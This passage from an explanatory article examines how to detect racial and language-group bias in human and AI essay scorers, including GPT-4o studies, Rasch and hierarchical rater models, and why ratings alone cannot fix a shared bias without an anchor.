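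Johnson and McCaffrey then found part of the cause. The letter pairs that most helped Asian students relative to American Indian and Alaska Native students included "pr", "ua", "tw" and "mo". Asian students more often repeated words from the question, such as "two" and "persuasive", and the letter pairs in those words raised their scores. Their answers also contained more distinct letter pairs, an average of 127 compared with 82. Because a pair was somewhat more likely to raise a score than to lower it, having more pairs was enough to give Asian students an advantage of about 0.07 points. The human raters had not given them this advantage when answers were equally good.

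Retraining the scorer with a penalty for group differences at equal true scores removed most of the differences but made it less accurate. At a penalty that balanced these two effects reasonably well, the PRMSE was about 0.60. Johnson and McCaffrey suggest that it might be best to have human raters score this question or to find a scorer with better features. They also warn that removing a difference by race could create one by gender.

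### GPT-4o and Asian American students

For a June 2024 draft covered by The Hechinger Report, Johnson and Mo Zhang, also of ETS, later prompted GPT-4o to score 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. They gave the model the human raters' scoring guide but no scored examples and no information about race.

On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-4o gave an average score of 2.8 and the human raters gave 3.7. For Asian American students the averages were 3.2 and 4.3, a gap of about 1.1 points. The gap was about 0.9 points for White, Black and Hispanic students alike. Johnson and Zhang also calculated each group's gap after adjusting for random error in the human ratings. They judged the extra penalty for Asian American students modest but too large to ignore.

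The unadjusted averages don't show whether GPT-4o scored equally good essays differently by race. GPT-4o rarely gave high scores: it awarded three 6s, where humans awarded 732. Human raters placed Asian Americans 0.6 points above the overall average, and GPT-4o placed them 0.4 above it. A program that moved every score a third of the way towards the middle would also reduce a 0.6-point gap to 0.4, with no difference between groups at equal true scores.

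Compression alone probably doesn't explain the other groups' results. Black and Hispanic students usually average lower than White students on American writing tests. If that held here, compression should have lowered their scores less than White students' scores, yet all three groups' scores fell by about the same amount. GPT-4o may therefore have scored Black and Hispanic students lower than White students with the same true scores, a possibility that is easy to miss when the headline is about Asian Americans. Averages rounded to a tenth of a point are too coarse to show whether it did.

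Several trained scorers have erred in the opposite direction. The Hechinger Report notes that a scorer from a 2021 competition, built on the language model BERT, gave Asian American students higher marks than human raters did on a reading test. The letter-pair scorer also favoured Asian students, and so did Ormerod's essay scorer if its SMDs are correct. A finding about how one scorer treats a racial group may therefore not hold for another.

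Few studies of newer models compare racial groups at equal true scores. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and a traditional automated scorer on 541 essays from grades 3 and 4. They compared English learners with other students, not racial groups. For English learners, the traditional scorer had larger overall gaps from the human scores, and the language models had subtler ones.

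A model's general severity can depend on its prompt. In Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Llama 3.1 70B scored American students' essays 0.39 points below human raters when the prompt gave only the scale, and 0.05 points below when it included the full rubric. GPT-OSS 120B scored 1.47 points below with only the scale and 0.68 below with the full rubric. The study did not compare racial groups, but a measured racial gap may also depend on the prompt.

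In *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*, Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on essays from PERSUADE 2.0, the public collection that Johnson and Zhang also used. Two people scored every essay, but the public files contain only one score for each, so Zhang and colleagues did not evaluate the models against true scores. They found that machine and human averages differed for some racial groups, and that the differences shrank when they added AI-written essays to the training data. The test sets held only 15 to 43 Asian and Pacific Islander students per essay question, too few to estimate the difference for that group precisely.

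The collection's published correlation between raters is 0.75. If reliability within each racial group is also about 0.75, comparing students with equal public human scores will show a false difference between groups of about a quarter of the gap between the groups' averages.

### Comparing within proficiency bands

A study of first language, not race, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (July 2026) used Gemma 3 27B, a model with downloadable weights. The model was trained on 480 scored essays and tested on 12,100 other TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages. Each essay in the public data is placed in a low, medium or high band based on at least two human ratings.

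Overall, the model seemed to treat the languages alike. It chose the human raters' band for 76.5 percent of German speakers' essays and 79.1 percent of Japanese speakers', and no language fell outside the range from 75.6 to 79.8 percent. Within bands, the results were very different:

| | German speakers | Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all essays | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Agreement, medium band | 63.6% | 91.9% |
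| Agreement, high band | 85.6% | 51.6% |
| Share of essays in high band | 61.2% | 17.1% |

The model tended to score German speakers higher than Japanese speakers in the same band. This moved some German speakers' essays from the medium band to the high band and some Japanese speakers' essays from high to medium, and the two errors roughly cancelled in the overall figures. Speakers of the four European languages in the study scored above speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean by 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the medium and 0.30 in the high. The mix of languages in the training essays did not explain the pattern, since Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of them but the model scored Korean speakers low for their band and Spanish speakers high.

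The study gives two possible explanations. The model may be biased, or the bands may be so wide that European writers' essays are better within each one. A medium essay could have a human score anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5, and a group with many high essays tends to have more of its medium essays near the top of that range. Regression to the mean adds to the effect, because a medium rating is more likely to be below the essay's true score for a German speaker than for a Japanese speaker.

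Both effects should make the model seem to favour whichever groups write best, and the results closely match this. The ranking of the 11 languages by their share of high essays is almost the same as their ranking by how generously the model scored them within bands, with a rank correlation of about 0.96.

Random error in the human ratings may explain only about half of the gap. Suppose each region's human scores follow a bell curve that fits its shares of low, medium and high essays, with a reliability of 0.8. A perfect scorer would then show a European advantage of about 0.17 points in the medium band, compared with the 0.33 that the study found. This is a rough calculation, and a lower reliability would explain more of the gap. A proper test would require the individual human ratings, which the public data don't include.

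### Bias that raters share

Correcting for random error doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share. Such a bias lowers both ratings of an essay by the same amount, so double scoring, which relies on the difference between them, can't detect it. The corrected tests, like the SMD, would still pass a program that copied the raters' bias and flag one that was free of it.

Johnson and McCaffrey state that their methods assume unbiased human true scores, and they want testing programmes to check the raters first. They suggest testing raters on answers that experts have already scored, or using statistical models that include a separate bias for each rater. They add that a few biased raters would do little harm if most raters were fair and answers were assigned to raters at random, since the bias would then behave much like random error.

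That defence works when only a minority of raters are biased, but not when most raters share a prejudice. If the true score is defined as the average over all raters, randomly assigned human ratings are unbiased on average by definition, even if the raters are prejudiced.

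## Statistical models of how each rater treats each group

Every test described so far uses human scores as the standard for judging the machine. Researchers can also check the humans by using a statistical model with a separate bias for each rater, of the kind Johnson and McCaffrey suggest. The model treats a human reader, a trained automated scorer and a prompted language model all as raters, so researchers can estimate how each one scores each group.

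### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory divides the variation in a set of scores among people, tasks, raters and error. Researchers first estimate the size of each part in a G-study. They then use those estimates in a D-study to predict how reliable scores would be with more tasks or raters.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model scored every essay three times. The variation divided up as follows:

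| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay (within a topic) | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Rater (severity) | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Rater × topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Rater × essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeated scoring by the same rater | 1,877 | 7.8% |

How much of this variation counts as error depends on how the scores are used. If one model scores every essay on a topic and a school only wants to rank them, the model's severity does not affect the ranking. The reliability of a single score is then 13,716 ÷ (13,716 + 3,471 + 1,877), or 0.72. If the essays must reach a fixed pass mark, severity also counts as error, and reliability falls to 0.59. Averaging the scores of four models chosen at random would raise these reliabilities to 0.91 and 0.85.

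Researchers can compare human and machine raters in the same way. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reported a reliability of 0.81 for human scores and 0.71 for AI scores, with two tasks and two raters.

The table has no separate row for racial bias. If one model marked Black students down and the others did not, the difference would fall under "rater × essay", along with every other disagreement about particular essays. If all 12 models marked Black students down equally, the bias would fall under "essay", because lower scores from every rater would make those essays look weaker.

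A shared bias can make scores look more reliable. In the earlier example, true scores had a variance of 1, random error had a variance of 0.5, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.667. Suppose two groups of equal size write equally well, and every rater takes 0.3 points off every score in one group. The variance that the raters agree on rises to 1.0225, and the calculated reliability rises to 0.672.

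A researcher can add student group as a factor in the design and estimate a rater-by-group variance. This variance measures how much raters differ in their treatment of the groups, but it does not show which raters favour White students and which favour Black students.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The psychometrician John Michael Linacre introduced the many-facet Rasch model in 1989. It gives each rater a severity of their own. Adapted to essays, the version that Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use is:

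log(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below it. The terms on the right are:

- θ, the student's ability or the quality of the work
- δ, the difficulty of the task
- α, the severity of the rater
- τₖ, the threshold for moving from k − 1 to k

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of the higher score, in units called logits. If θ is 1 and every other term is 0, the log-odds are 1, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and a rater choosing between the two scores gives the higher one 73 percent of the time. If the rater's severity is 1 instead of 0, this falls to 50 percent.

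The model separates severity from quality by comparing raters who scored the same work. If Ana scores the same essays lower than Ben does, she is more severe than he is. If Ben and Carla also scored some of the same essays, the model can use Ben's scores to compare Ana with Carla, even though Ana and Carla have no essays in common.

Researchers can then remove differences in severity from human scores. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) fitted the model to scores from 12 human raters and calculated the score each learner could expect from a rater of average severity. It used these adjusted scores as the reference for judging language models, so that a learner's strict raters would not distort the comparison.

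The standard model assumes that all raters are equally consistent, and *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that this may be unrealistic. In *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment*, Wang, Wu and Qiu (2025) object that the model also assumes a better student has a better chance of passing with every rater, however strict. A rater who passed students at random would violate that assumption. Generalized versions multiply the student's ability, θ, by a number for each rater, which is small for raters who barely distinguish strong work from weak.

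### Differential rater functioning

Differential rater functioning means that a rater is more severe with one group than with another at equal true scores. To measure it, researchers add a rater-by-group interaction, β:

log(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ − β

Each combination of rater and group has its own β. Suppose a rater's β is 0 for White students and 0.4 for Black students. For work where the log-odds would otherwise be 1, the chance of the higher score is 73 percent for a White student and 65 percent for a Black student. A rater can have these β values and a low α, which would make them generous overall but less so to Black students.

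Researchers can also estimate a rater's severity separately on each group's work and compare the two values. Both methods require them to decide what counts as equal work. If they measure β against the other raters' scores, it shows only how a rater's scores differ from those.

According to *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (2024), the Duolingo English Test already checks all the automated scorers it uses for open-ended writing and speaking. It checks whether scores differ by characteristics such as gender and first language after controlling for the quality of the response.

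### Rasch studies of language models

Most recent work of this kind measures how strict language models are, or how their strictness varies between tasks. Sunkavalli found that 12 models' average scores on the Brazilian essays ranged from 189 points below the human reference (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30 points above it (Llama 3.3 70B). All 12 models' scores had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation did not reveal the differences in severity. On four sets of English essays, the models' average scores spanned 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by 1 percent or less.

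Severity also changed with each new version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. If bias changes as much as severity does, researchers will have to estimate it again whenever a testing programme updates its model.

In *Judging the Judges*, presented in April 2026, a language model was about as severe as a human expert overall, but more lenient on the development of ideas and stricter on language conventions. Extra strictness about conventions could disadvantage students who write in African American English, though the study did not compare racial groups.

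*Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) used a related model to compare three kinds of rater. The language model was the most lenient, a trained machine-learning model was the strictest, and the human raters fell in between. The study estimated interactions between raters and classroom scenarios, again not between raters and race. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to human and machine ratings of summaries. Severities from separately fitted models have different zero points, so researchers must link the two scales before comparing a human's severity with a machine's.

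Sachdeva and Boudol tested the effect of the race of the people a text attacked, not the race of its author. They had nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate 5,990 social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. They fixed each comment's score and each question's difficulty at values estimated from human ratings, then estimated how much each model's severity for each of 14 target groups differed from its overall severity.

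Of the 126 interactions, 82 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 13, even at a lenient 10 percent threshold. All nine models were more likely to find hatefulness in comments about Muslims than their overall severity would predict. For comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally less likely to find hatefulness than their overall severity would predict, while the less capable ones were more likely to.

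These results show that the method can detect group-specific behaviour in language models, but not that the models were wrong, because the comments' scores came from human ratings. Earlier work by Sachdeva and others found that people rate comments differently when the target is a group they identify with, so those ratings may also be biased.

A further problem affects any comparison of groups with different average scores. On two of the four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found that all 11 models tested scored weak essays relatively generously and strong essays relatively harshly. To avoid regression to the mean, Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one human rater's score and compared the models' scores with another rater's. This compression was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth.

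In a model that gives each rater a single severity, compression has the same effect as the shrinkage described earlier. A rater-by-group term would show a bias in favor of the lower-scoring group even if the machine treated equally good essays identically. Compression could also hide a real bias against that group.

### The hierarchical rater model

The many-facet model connects a student's ability directly to the scores that raters report. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, insert the true score between them. In the hierarchical rater model (HRM), scores arise in steps:

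1. Each student has an ability, θ, drawn from a bell curve.
2. Ability and the difficulty of the task determine the probability of each possible true score, ξ, for a piece of work.
3. Each rater reads the work and reports a score, k, which may differ from ξ.

Patz and colleagues call ξ the "ideal rating", the score that an unbiased and perfectly reliable rater would give. Nobody observes this score, so the model estimates it from the pooled ratings. The estimate is the consensus of the raters in the data, adjusted for how consistent each one is.

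The last step has this formula:

probability of reporting k ∝ exp(−[k − (ξ + φ)]² ÷ (2ψ²))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Researchers calculate the right-hand side for every possible score, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rater's bias, φ, shifts the most likely score up or down, and the rater's inconsistency, ψ, determines how widely the reported scores scatter. If φ is the same for every group, it measures only the rater's severity, with the sign reversed.

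On a scale from 1 to 3, with a true score of 2, an inconsistency of 0.5 and a rater with φ = 0, the formula gives 0.135, 1 and 0.135 for scores of 1, 2 and 3. Dividing each value by their sum, 1.271, gives probabilities of 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. If φ is −0.5, the centre moves to 1.5, so scores of 1 and 2 become equally likely. The table adds the results for true scores of 1 and 3.

| True score | φ | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 | Chance of a 3 | Expected score |
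|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.12 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 2.00 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2.88 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.49 |

The same φ lowers ratings by about half a point at a true score of 2 but only a tenth of a point at a true score of 1, because the rater can't give a score below the bottom of the scale. A biased rater could therefore have little visible effect on scores on a very hard test, where most work earns the lowest score, and a much larger effect on an easier one.

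The effect of a rater's bias on scores also depends on ψ. A rater with φ = −0.25 and ψ = 0.5 gives work with a true score of 2 an average score of 1.78. With the same φ but ψ = 0.1, the rater gives that work a 2 almost every time, so the bias has almost no effect on scores. Researchers should therefore convert φ into expected scores before judging whether the bias matters.

It also makes φ hard to estimate for the most consistent raters. In Patz and colleagues' analysis of three questions from a Florida mathematics test, two raters almost always agreed with the consensus. The 95 percent interval for φ ran from about −0.45 to 0.44 for each, because any value in that range would have produced the same scores.

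Consistency here means closeness to the true score, after allowing for φ. A language model that gives an essay the same score every time can still have a high ψ if it scores some essays too high and others too low.

### A separate bias for each group

To turn the HRM into a fairness test, researchers estimate two values of φ for each rater, one for each group's work. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, did this for ratings of Black and White teachers. The quantity of interest is the difference:

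Δφ = φ for Black authors − φ for White authors

A fair rater has a Δφ of 0. If a rater's φ is 0 for White students and −0.5 for Black students, the rater's average score for an essay with a true score of 2 will be 2.0 if a White student wrote it and about 1.5 if a Black student did. Researchers usually fit the model by simulation, which produces a range of plausible values for Δφ. If the whole 95 percent range lies below 0, they have evidence that the rater is harsher with Black students, relative to the model's estimates of the true scores.

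Hardy's formal condition for fairness is stricter. It requires that, among pieces of work with the same true score, every reported score be equally likely for each group. This is the separation criterion that Johnson and McCaffrey used, applied to one rater at a time. A rater whose φ is the same for every group can still fail the condition if ψ differs between groups. For example, when φ = 0 and the true score is 2, a rater gives a wrong score 21 percent of the time if ψ is 0.5 and 55 percent of the time if ψ is 1, although the average score is 2.0 in both cases. If a rater had the higher ψ only for essays in an unfamiliar dialect, the students who wrote them would get less accurate scores, but their average score would not be lower.

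Mariano and Junker (2007), in *Covariates of the Rating Process in Hierarchical Models for Multiple Ratings*, provide the general method, which places a linear model inside the HRM so that φ becomes a sum of effects, such as a rater's own tendency plus the effect of training. Patz and colleagues had already used a simple form of this to compare three ways of distributing work in Florida. Raters who scored whole test booklets had an average φ of −0.076, compared with −0.189 for those who scored one question each and −0.148 for those who scored blocks of questions. The whole-booklet raters were also less consistent.

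Replacing the scoring arrangement with the author's race in the model gives a group effect. Adding the same effect to every rater's φ means assuming that all raters treat the group alike, so testing individual raters requires a separate effect for each. The researcher must also set some of these quantities to fixed values, because adding a constant to one set of effects and subtracting it from another can leave the predicted scores unchanged.

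The same approach can deal with compression. Patz and colleagues suggest letting φ vary with the true score, so that a rater who avoids extreme scores has a positive φ for weak work and a negative φ for strong work. Researchers could then test whether race makes any further difference.

### Why repeated ratings are not independent evidence

Ten people's ratings of one essay give a good estimate of the score that essay deserves, but much less information about how well the student writes in general, since the student may have found the topic unusually easy or hard.

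The many-facet model, as researchers usually fit it, does not make this distinction. It treats the ten ratings as independent given ability, task and severity, as though the student had written ten essays. The HRM treats them as independent only given the essay's true score. More ratings make the estimate of that true score more precise, but uncertainty about the student's ability remains until the student writes more essays.

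Generalizability theory contains the same idea:

error variance = task variance ÷ tasks + rating variance ÷ (tasks × ratings per task)

Suppose a student writes one essay, and the task variance and the rating variance are both 0.5. With one rating, the error variance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. With ten ratings, it falls to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and adding more ratings cannot bring it below 0.5. Treating the ten ratings as independent would give 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1, less than a fifth of the correct figure.

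Patz and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulation of 500 students, five tasks and three raters. They generated the data from the HRM, so that model was bound to do well. For the strongest student, whose true ability was 6.03, the many-facet model gave a 95 percent interval from 1.98 to 3.78, which missed the true value. The HRM gave a wider interval, from 1.89 to 6.12, which contained it.

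Their Florida data are a fairer test. Thirty-eight raters scored 557 students' answers to 11 questions, and each answer received six ratings. The HRM fitted far better than the many-facet model, with misfit of 35,198 against 55,667 on a measure that penalises extra parameters. For one student, going from 3 questions to 11 narrowed the interval for ability from 2.54 to 2.03 units. Tripling the number of ratings then narrowed it only to 1.92. For another student, the extra ratings widened the interval, possibly because the raters disagreed about the student's answers.

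For detecting racial bias, I think the case for the HRM is stronger than the case for Rasch models. A testing programme can't discard inconsistent raters from scores it has already issued, and a method that understates its own uncertainty will find biases that aren't there. Researchers in the Rasch tradition may not be persuaded by the HRM's better fit. As Sachdeva and Boudol explain, that tradition holds that the data should fit the model, and treats poor fit as a sign that something is wrong with the raters or the test. Linacre, in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, called for a "truly measurement-based" version of the HRM.

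Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022) found that the hierarchical rater model (HRM) consistently did better than a model with no rater effects. They also found that differences between raters substantially reduced the accuracy of ability estimates, and that a second rating recovered some of the loss.

The HRM does not make repeated scores from the same language model independent. In Sunkavalli's data, averaging three scores of an essay from one model would reduce the variance due to repeated scoring from 1,877 to 626, but the variance of 3,471 due to how that model scores that particular essay would remain. If researchers entered the three scores as three raters, the HRM would treat their agreement as evidence about the true score. The same problem could arise with different models that have similar scoring tendencies.

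### What data the models need

Raters must score some of the same essays. If two raters score entirely different essays, the ratings alone can't separate strict scoring from weak essays. Estimating bias requires shared essays from both groups. If two raters share only White students' essays, their scores provide no direct comparison of how they treat Black students.

The estimates for one rater also depend on which other ratings are in the data. In the Florida study, one rater's estimated inconsistency was 0.05 when the analysis covered three questions under a single scoring arrangement. It rose to 0.37 when Patz and colleagues added the other questions and the ratings from the other arrangements.

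Each rater must score enough work from each group. In one part of the Florida study, a rater who scored 915 answers had a 95 percent interval for φ from −0.13 to 0.01. A rater who scored 70 had one from −1.16 to −0.26, more than six times as wide, though part of that width came from the rater's greater inconsistency. If a rater has scored only 70 essays by Black students, the estimate of Δφ will be about that uncertain, no matter how many essays by White students the rater has scored.

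Work should be assigned to raters at random, or the model should include whatever determined the assignment. Patz and colleagues treat missing ratings as missing at random, but warn that this assumption can fail when experts reread selected work. This problem arises in Texas, where experts rate only essays on which the first two readers disagreed by more than a point. The essays that schools ask to have rescored are also a selected group.

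Random assignment also protects against influences that the model omits. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* notes that most of these models assume a rater's severity does not depend on the order in which work arrives. If raters become stricter during the day and essays from a mostly Black school arrive last, the change will look like racial bias.

Machine ratings are easy to collect because every language model can score every essay. Usable human ratings are harder to obtain. The Brazilian collection gives one set of human scores for each essay and does not identify the rater, so Sunkavalli could use those scores only to set the zero point for severity, not to study the human raters. To compare racial bias in humans and machines with these statistical models, researchers need a collection that includes the individual human ratings, an identifier for each rater and the race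 of each essay's author.

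## What ratings alone cannot reveal

Suppose several human raters and a machine have all scored the same thousands of essays, and researchers know who gave each score and each writer's race. They still could not work out any rater's racial bias from the scores alone, only how much one rater's bias differs from another's.

### One unknown too many

Take two human raters, Ana and Ben, and a machine. Write each gap as group B's average minus group A's. A negative gap then means that group B scored lower, and a negative bias means that the rater was harsher on group B. (This reverses the earlier gap equations but matches the direction of Δφ.) Ana's scores show a gap of −0.5, Ben's −0.3 and the machine's −0.1:

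−0.5 = true gap + Ana's bias

−0.3 = true gap + Ben's bias

−0.1 = true gap + machine's bias

These three equations contain four unknowns. In general, with R raters there are R observed gaps but R + 1 unknowns, which are each rater's bias and the true gap.

A true gap of −0.3 with biases of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 produces the same observed gaps as a true gap of 0 with biases of −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1. Adding any constant to the true gap and subtracting it from every bias leaves the observed gaps unchanged.

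To choose between these solutions, researchers need an anchor, which is a quantity they assume to be free of bias so that they can measure other biases against it. The results depend on which anchor they choose:

| Assumption | True gap | Ana's bias | Ben's bias | Machine's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The biases average zero | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| The true gap is zero | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
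| Ben is unbiased | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| The machine is unbiased | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

Depending on the assumption, the machine favours group B by 0.2 points, penalises it by 0.1 or has no bias. All four rows fit the ratings perfectly, so tests of fit cannot distinguish them. But in every row the machine is 0.4 points more favourable to group B than Ana is.

The 0.4 difference between Ana and the machine does show that at least one of them has a bias of 0.2 or more in either direction.

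The rater models have the same problem. In the many-facet model, if every group B student's ability and every rater's β for group B both increase by 0.3 logits, the probability of every score stays the same.

Any estimate of shared rater bias from the hierarchical rater model would depend on the model's formula, which treats true scores as whole numbers. If every rater took half a point off group B's essays, the raters would split between two neighbouring scores more often on those essays, and this could show up in the model's estimate as bias. But they would also split more often if group B's essays tended to fall between two score points, or if the raters were less consistent with them.

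### What each anchor assumes

A true gap of zero is a reasonable anchor if the two groups write equally well and the students who took the test are typical of their groups. Unequal schooling in the United States makes this doubtful. If the true gap is −0.3, Ben is fair, but an anchor of zero makes him look 0.3 points too harsh on group B. Researchers can make the true gap zero by showing raters the same essays attributed to writers from different groups.

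Researchers can also compare ratings with a true gap other than zero if they know that gap from other evidence. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) is an example for gender, not race, on a German test for foreign university applicants. Women scored 0.44 logits higher than men in writing and 0.20 higher in speaking. Following Myford and Wolfe, Eckes explains that such a gap is evidence of bias by the raters as a group only if researchers already know whether the groups should differ. A meta-analysis of 165 studies had found a slight female advantage in verbal ability, so Eckes concluded that the raters as a group were not biased.

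This anchor was rough. The meta-analysis put women's advantage at 0.09 standard deviations in essay writing and 0.33 in speaking, but the German test showed the larger advantage in writing. (The two logit scales aren't strictly comparable.) Applied to race, the approach could also be circular, because most of what researchers know about racial gaps in writing comes from scored essays, and those scores may contain the bias the researchers want to measure.

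The average rater is the most common anchor, often because the software supplies it. The manual for Facets, a widely used program for many-facet models, defines the size of a bias relative to the overall measures from the main analysis (Winsteps' *Table 13 Bias report*). *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* sets the mean of raters' biases towards individual students to zero. This anchor is sound if the biases of the raters in the study cancel out. A bias the raters share can't cancel out, so it becomes part of the estimated true gap.

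The average gap also depends on which raters are in the study. If researchers added two more machines with gaps of −0.1, the average would move from −0.3 to −0.22. The first machine's estimated bias would fall from 0.2 to 0.12, and Ben, who had seemed unbiased, would seem 0.08 too harsh on group B, even though neither had changed any scores.

Another option is to measure raters against experts' scores. Wind, in *Rater agreement, error, and accuracy*, judged 20 raters of the Georgia High School Writing Test against an expert committee's scores on 365 essays. The comparison works only if the experts apply the rubric correctly and don't share the other raters' prejudices. Long experience with a rubric is good evidence that they apply it correctly, but much weaker evidence that they are free of prejudice.

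Hiding a student's race removes one source of bias if raters can't work it out from the essay. Race may be hard to hide when a student writes about a neighbourhood or a family tradition, and harder still in recorded speech or video. On the German test, every essay and cassette carried the examinee's full name. The test institute later replaced names with numbers, but raters could still hear whether a speaker was a man or a woman.

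Blind rating also does not remove any bias against the language itself. A rater can take a point off a science answer for African American English grammar without knowing or guessing the student's race. If researchers used that rater's blind scores as the anchor, they would count the lost point as part of the true gap.

In some fields, a later outcome can show whether a rating was correct. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a radiologist's reading, which a biopsy can later confirm. Essays have no equally decisive test, but later course grades might serve as an anchor, as student achievement might for ratings of teaching. Researchers who use grades this way must assume that grades depend on the same skill as the essay score and reflect it equally well in both groups. The essay score must also not affect the grades, for example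 by sending low scorers into a remedial course.

The outside measure can also be biased. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) examines tools that predict whether a person will commit another crime. Developers check these tools against arrests because nobody can observe all offences, but police may be more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct. On two real data sets, the study found that even small biases in the arrest records could cast doubt on a conclusion about a tool's fairness.

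The same can happen with essays. Suppose later grades, converted to the essay scale, imply a true gap of −0.2. The machine then appears to favour group B by 0.1. But if the teachers who gave those grades marked group B 0.15 too low, the true gap is −0.05 and the machine is biased against group B by 0.05.

### The same problem with test questions

Test developers have faced this problem for decades with individual questions. A question shows differential item functioning, or item bias, if it is harder for one group than for equally able people in another. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) dates the term to the late 1970s and notes that the best available measure of ability is often the test containing the question. Developers therefore judge each question against the others, much as researchers judge raters against each other.

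*Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) sets out the same algebra for test questions. If a group does better on every question, its members may be more able, or every question may favour them by the same amount. In the paper's example, a five-question test has three fair questions and two that favour the group, by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. The table shows what happens if a developer wrongly treats question 5 as fair, and adds the case where the developer assumes that the biases average zero.

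| | Questions 1 to 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Error in the group's average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual bias | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Question 5 assumed fair | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 too high |
| Biases assumed to average zero | −0.28 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.28 too high |

Both assumptions make the three fair questions look biased against the group. A developer could instead assume that the median bias is zero, which gives the correct result here because most of the questions are fair. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) calls the search for biased questions ill-posed without known anchors or a further assumption, and considers it reasonable to assume that relatively few questions are biased. Wallin and Huang stress that the answers alone cannot justify such an assumption.

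The choice of anchor matters on real tests too. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compared two groups who took a 13-question exam in back-to-back sessions. With question 1 as the anchor, every other question except question 9 seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. An automatic selection rule chose question 12 as the anchor instead.

The assumption that most are unbiased is harder to defend for raters than for test questions. A long test can cover many topics, so if a passage about sailing puts some students at a disadvantage, that is little evidence that the next passage will. Raters on one test usually have the same training and rubric, and often similar backgrounds, so a prejudice that affects one may affect most. With only three raters, "most" also means just two. The median rule would make Ben the anchor in the earlier example,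 but it would make the machine the anchor if researchers added two more machines like it.

Researchers have also applied item-bias tests to automated scores. In *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias*, Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2022) trained a scorer on children's spoken answers to one question from an American test of English proficiency. They used home language as an indicator of race, so their results are strictly about language. Among children with the same estimated overall proficiency, neither the machine's scores nor the human raters' scores differed significantly between Spanish speakers and speakers of six other languages. But human raters score all the spoken answers on that test. If overall proficiency depends partly on those scores, a bias against one group on every spoken answer would also lower that group's estimated proficiency, and the item-bias test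 could miss it.

### Several measures of one outcome

Researchers are in a stronger position if they have several kinds of measure, each with its own sources of error. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with American healthcare data that Obermeyer and colleagues had used to study a commercial algorithm. The algorithm helped decide which patients should get extra care, and it predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for health. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Cost here corresponds to the human label in automated scoring, and health corresponds to the true score.

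Boeschoten and colleagues treated health as an unobserved quantity that influences eight measures: two kinds of cost, the number of chronic conditions, blood pressure, cholesterol, and the severity of diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure. They estimated how a patient's earlier records and race predicted health, then calculated each patient's risk score with race set to the same value for everyone.

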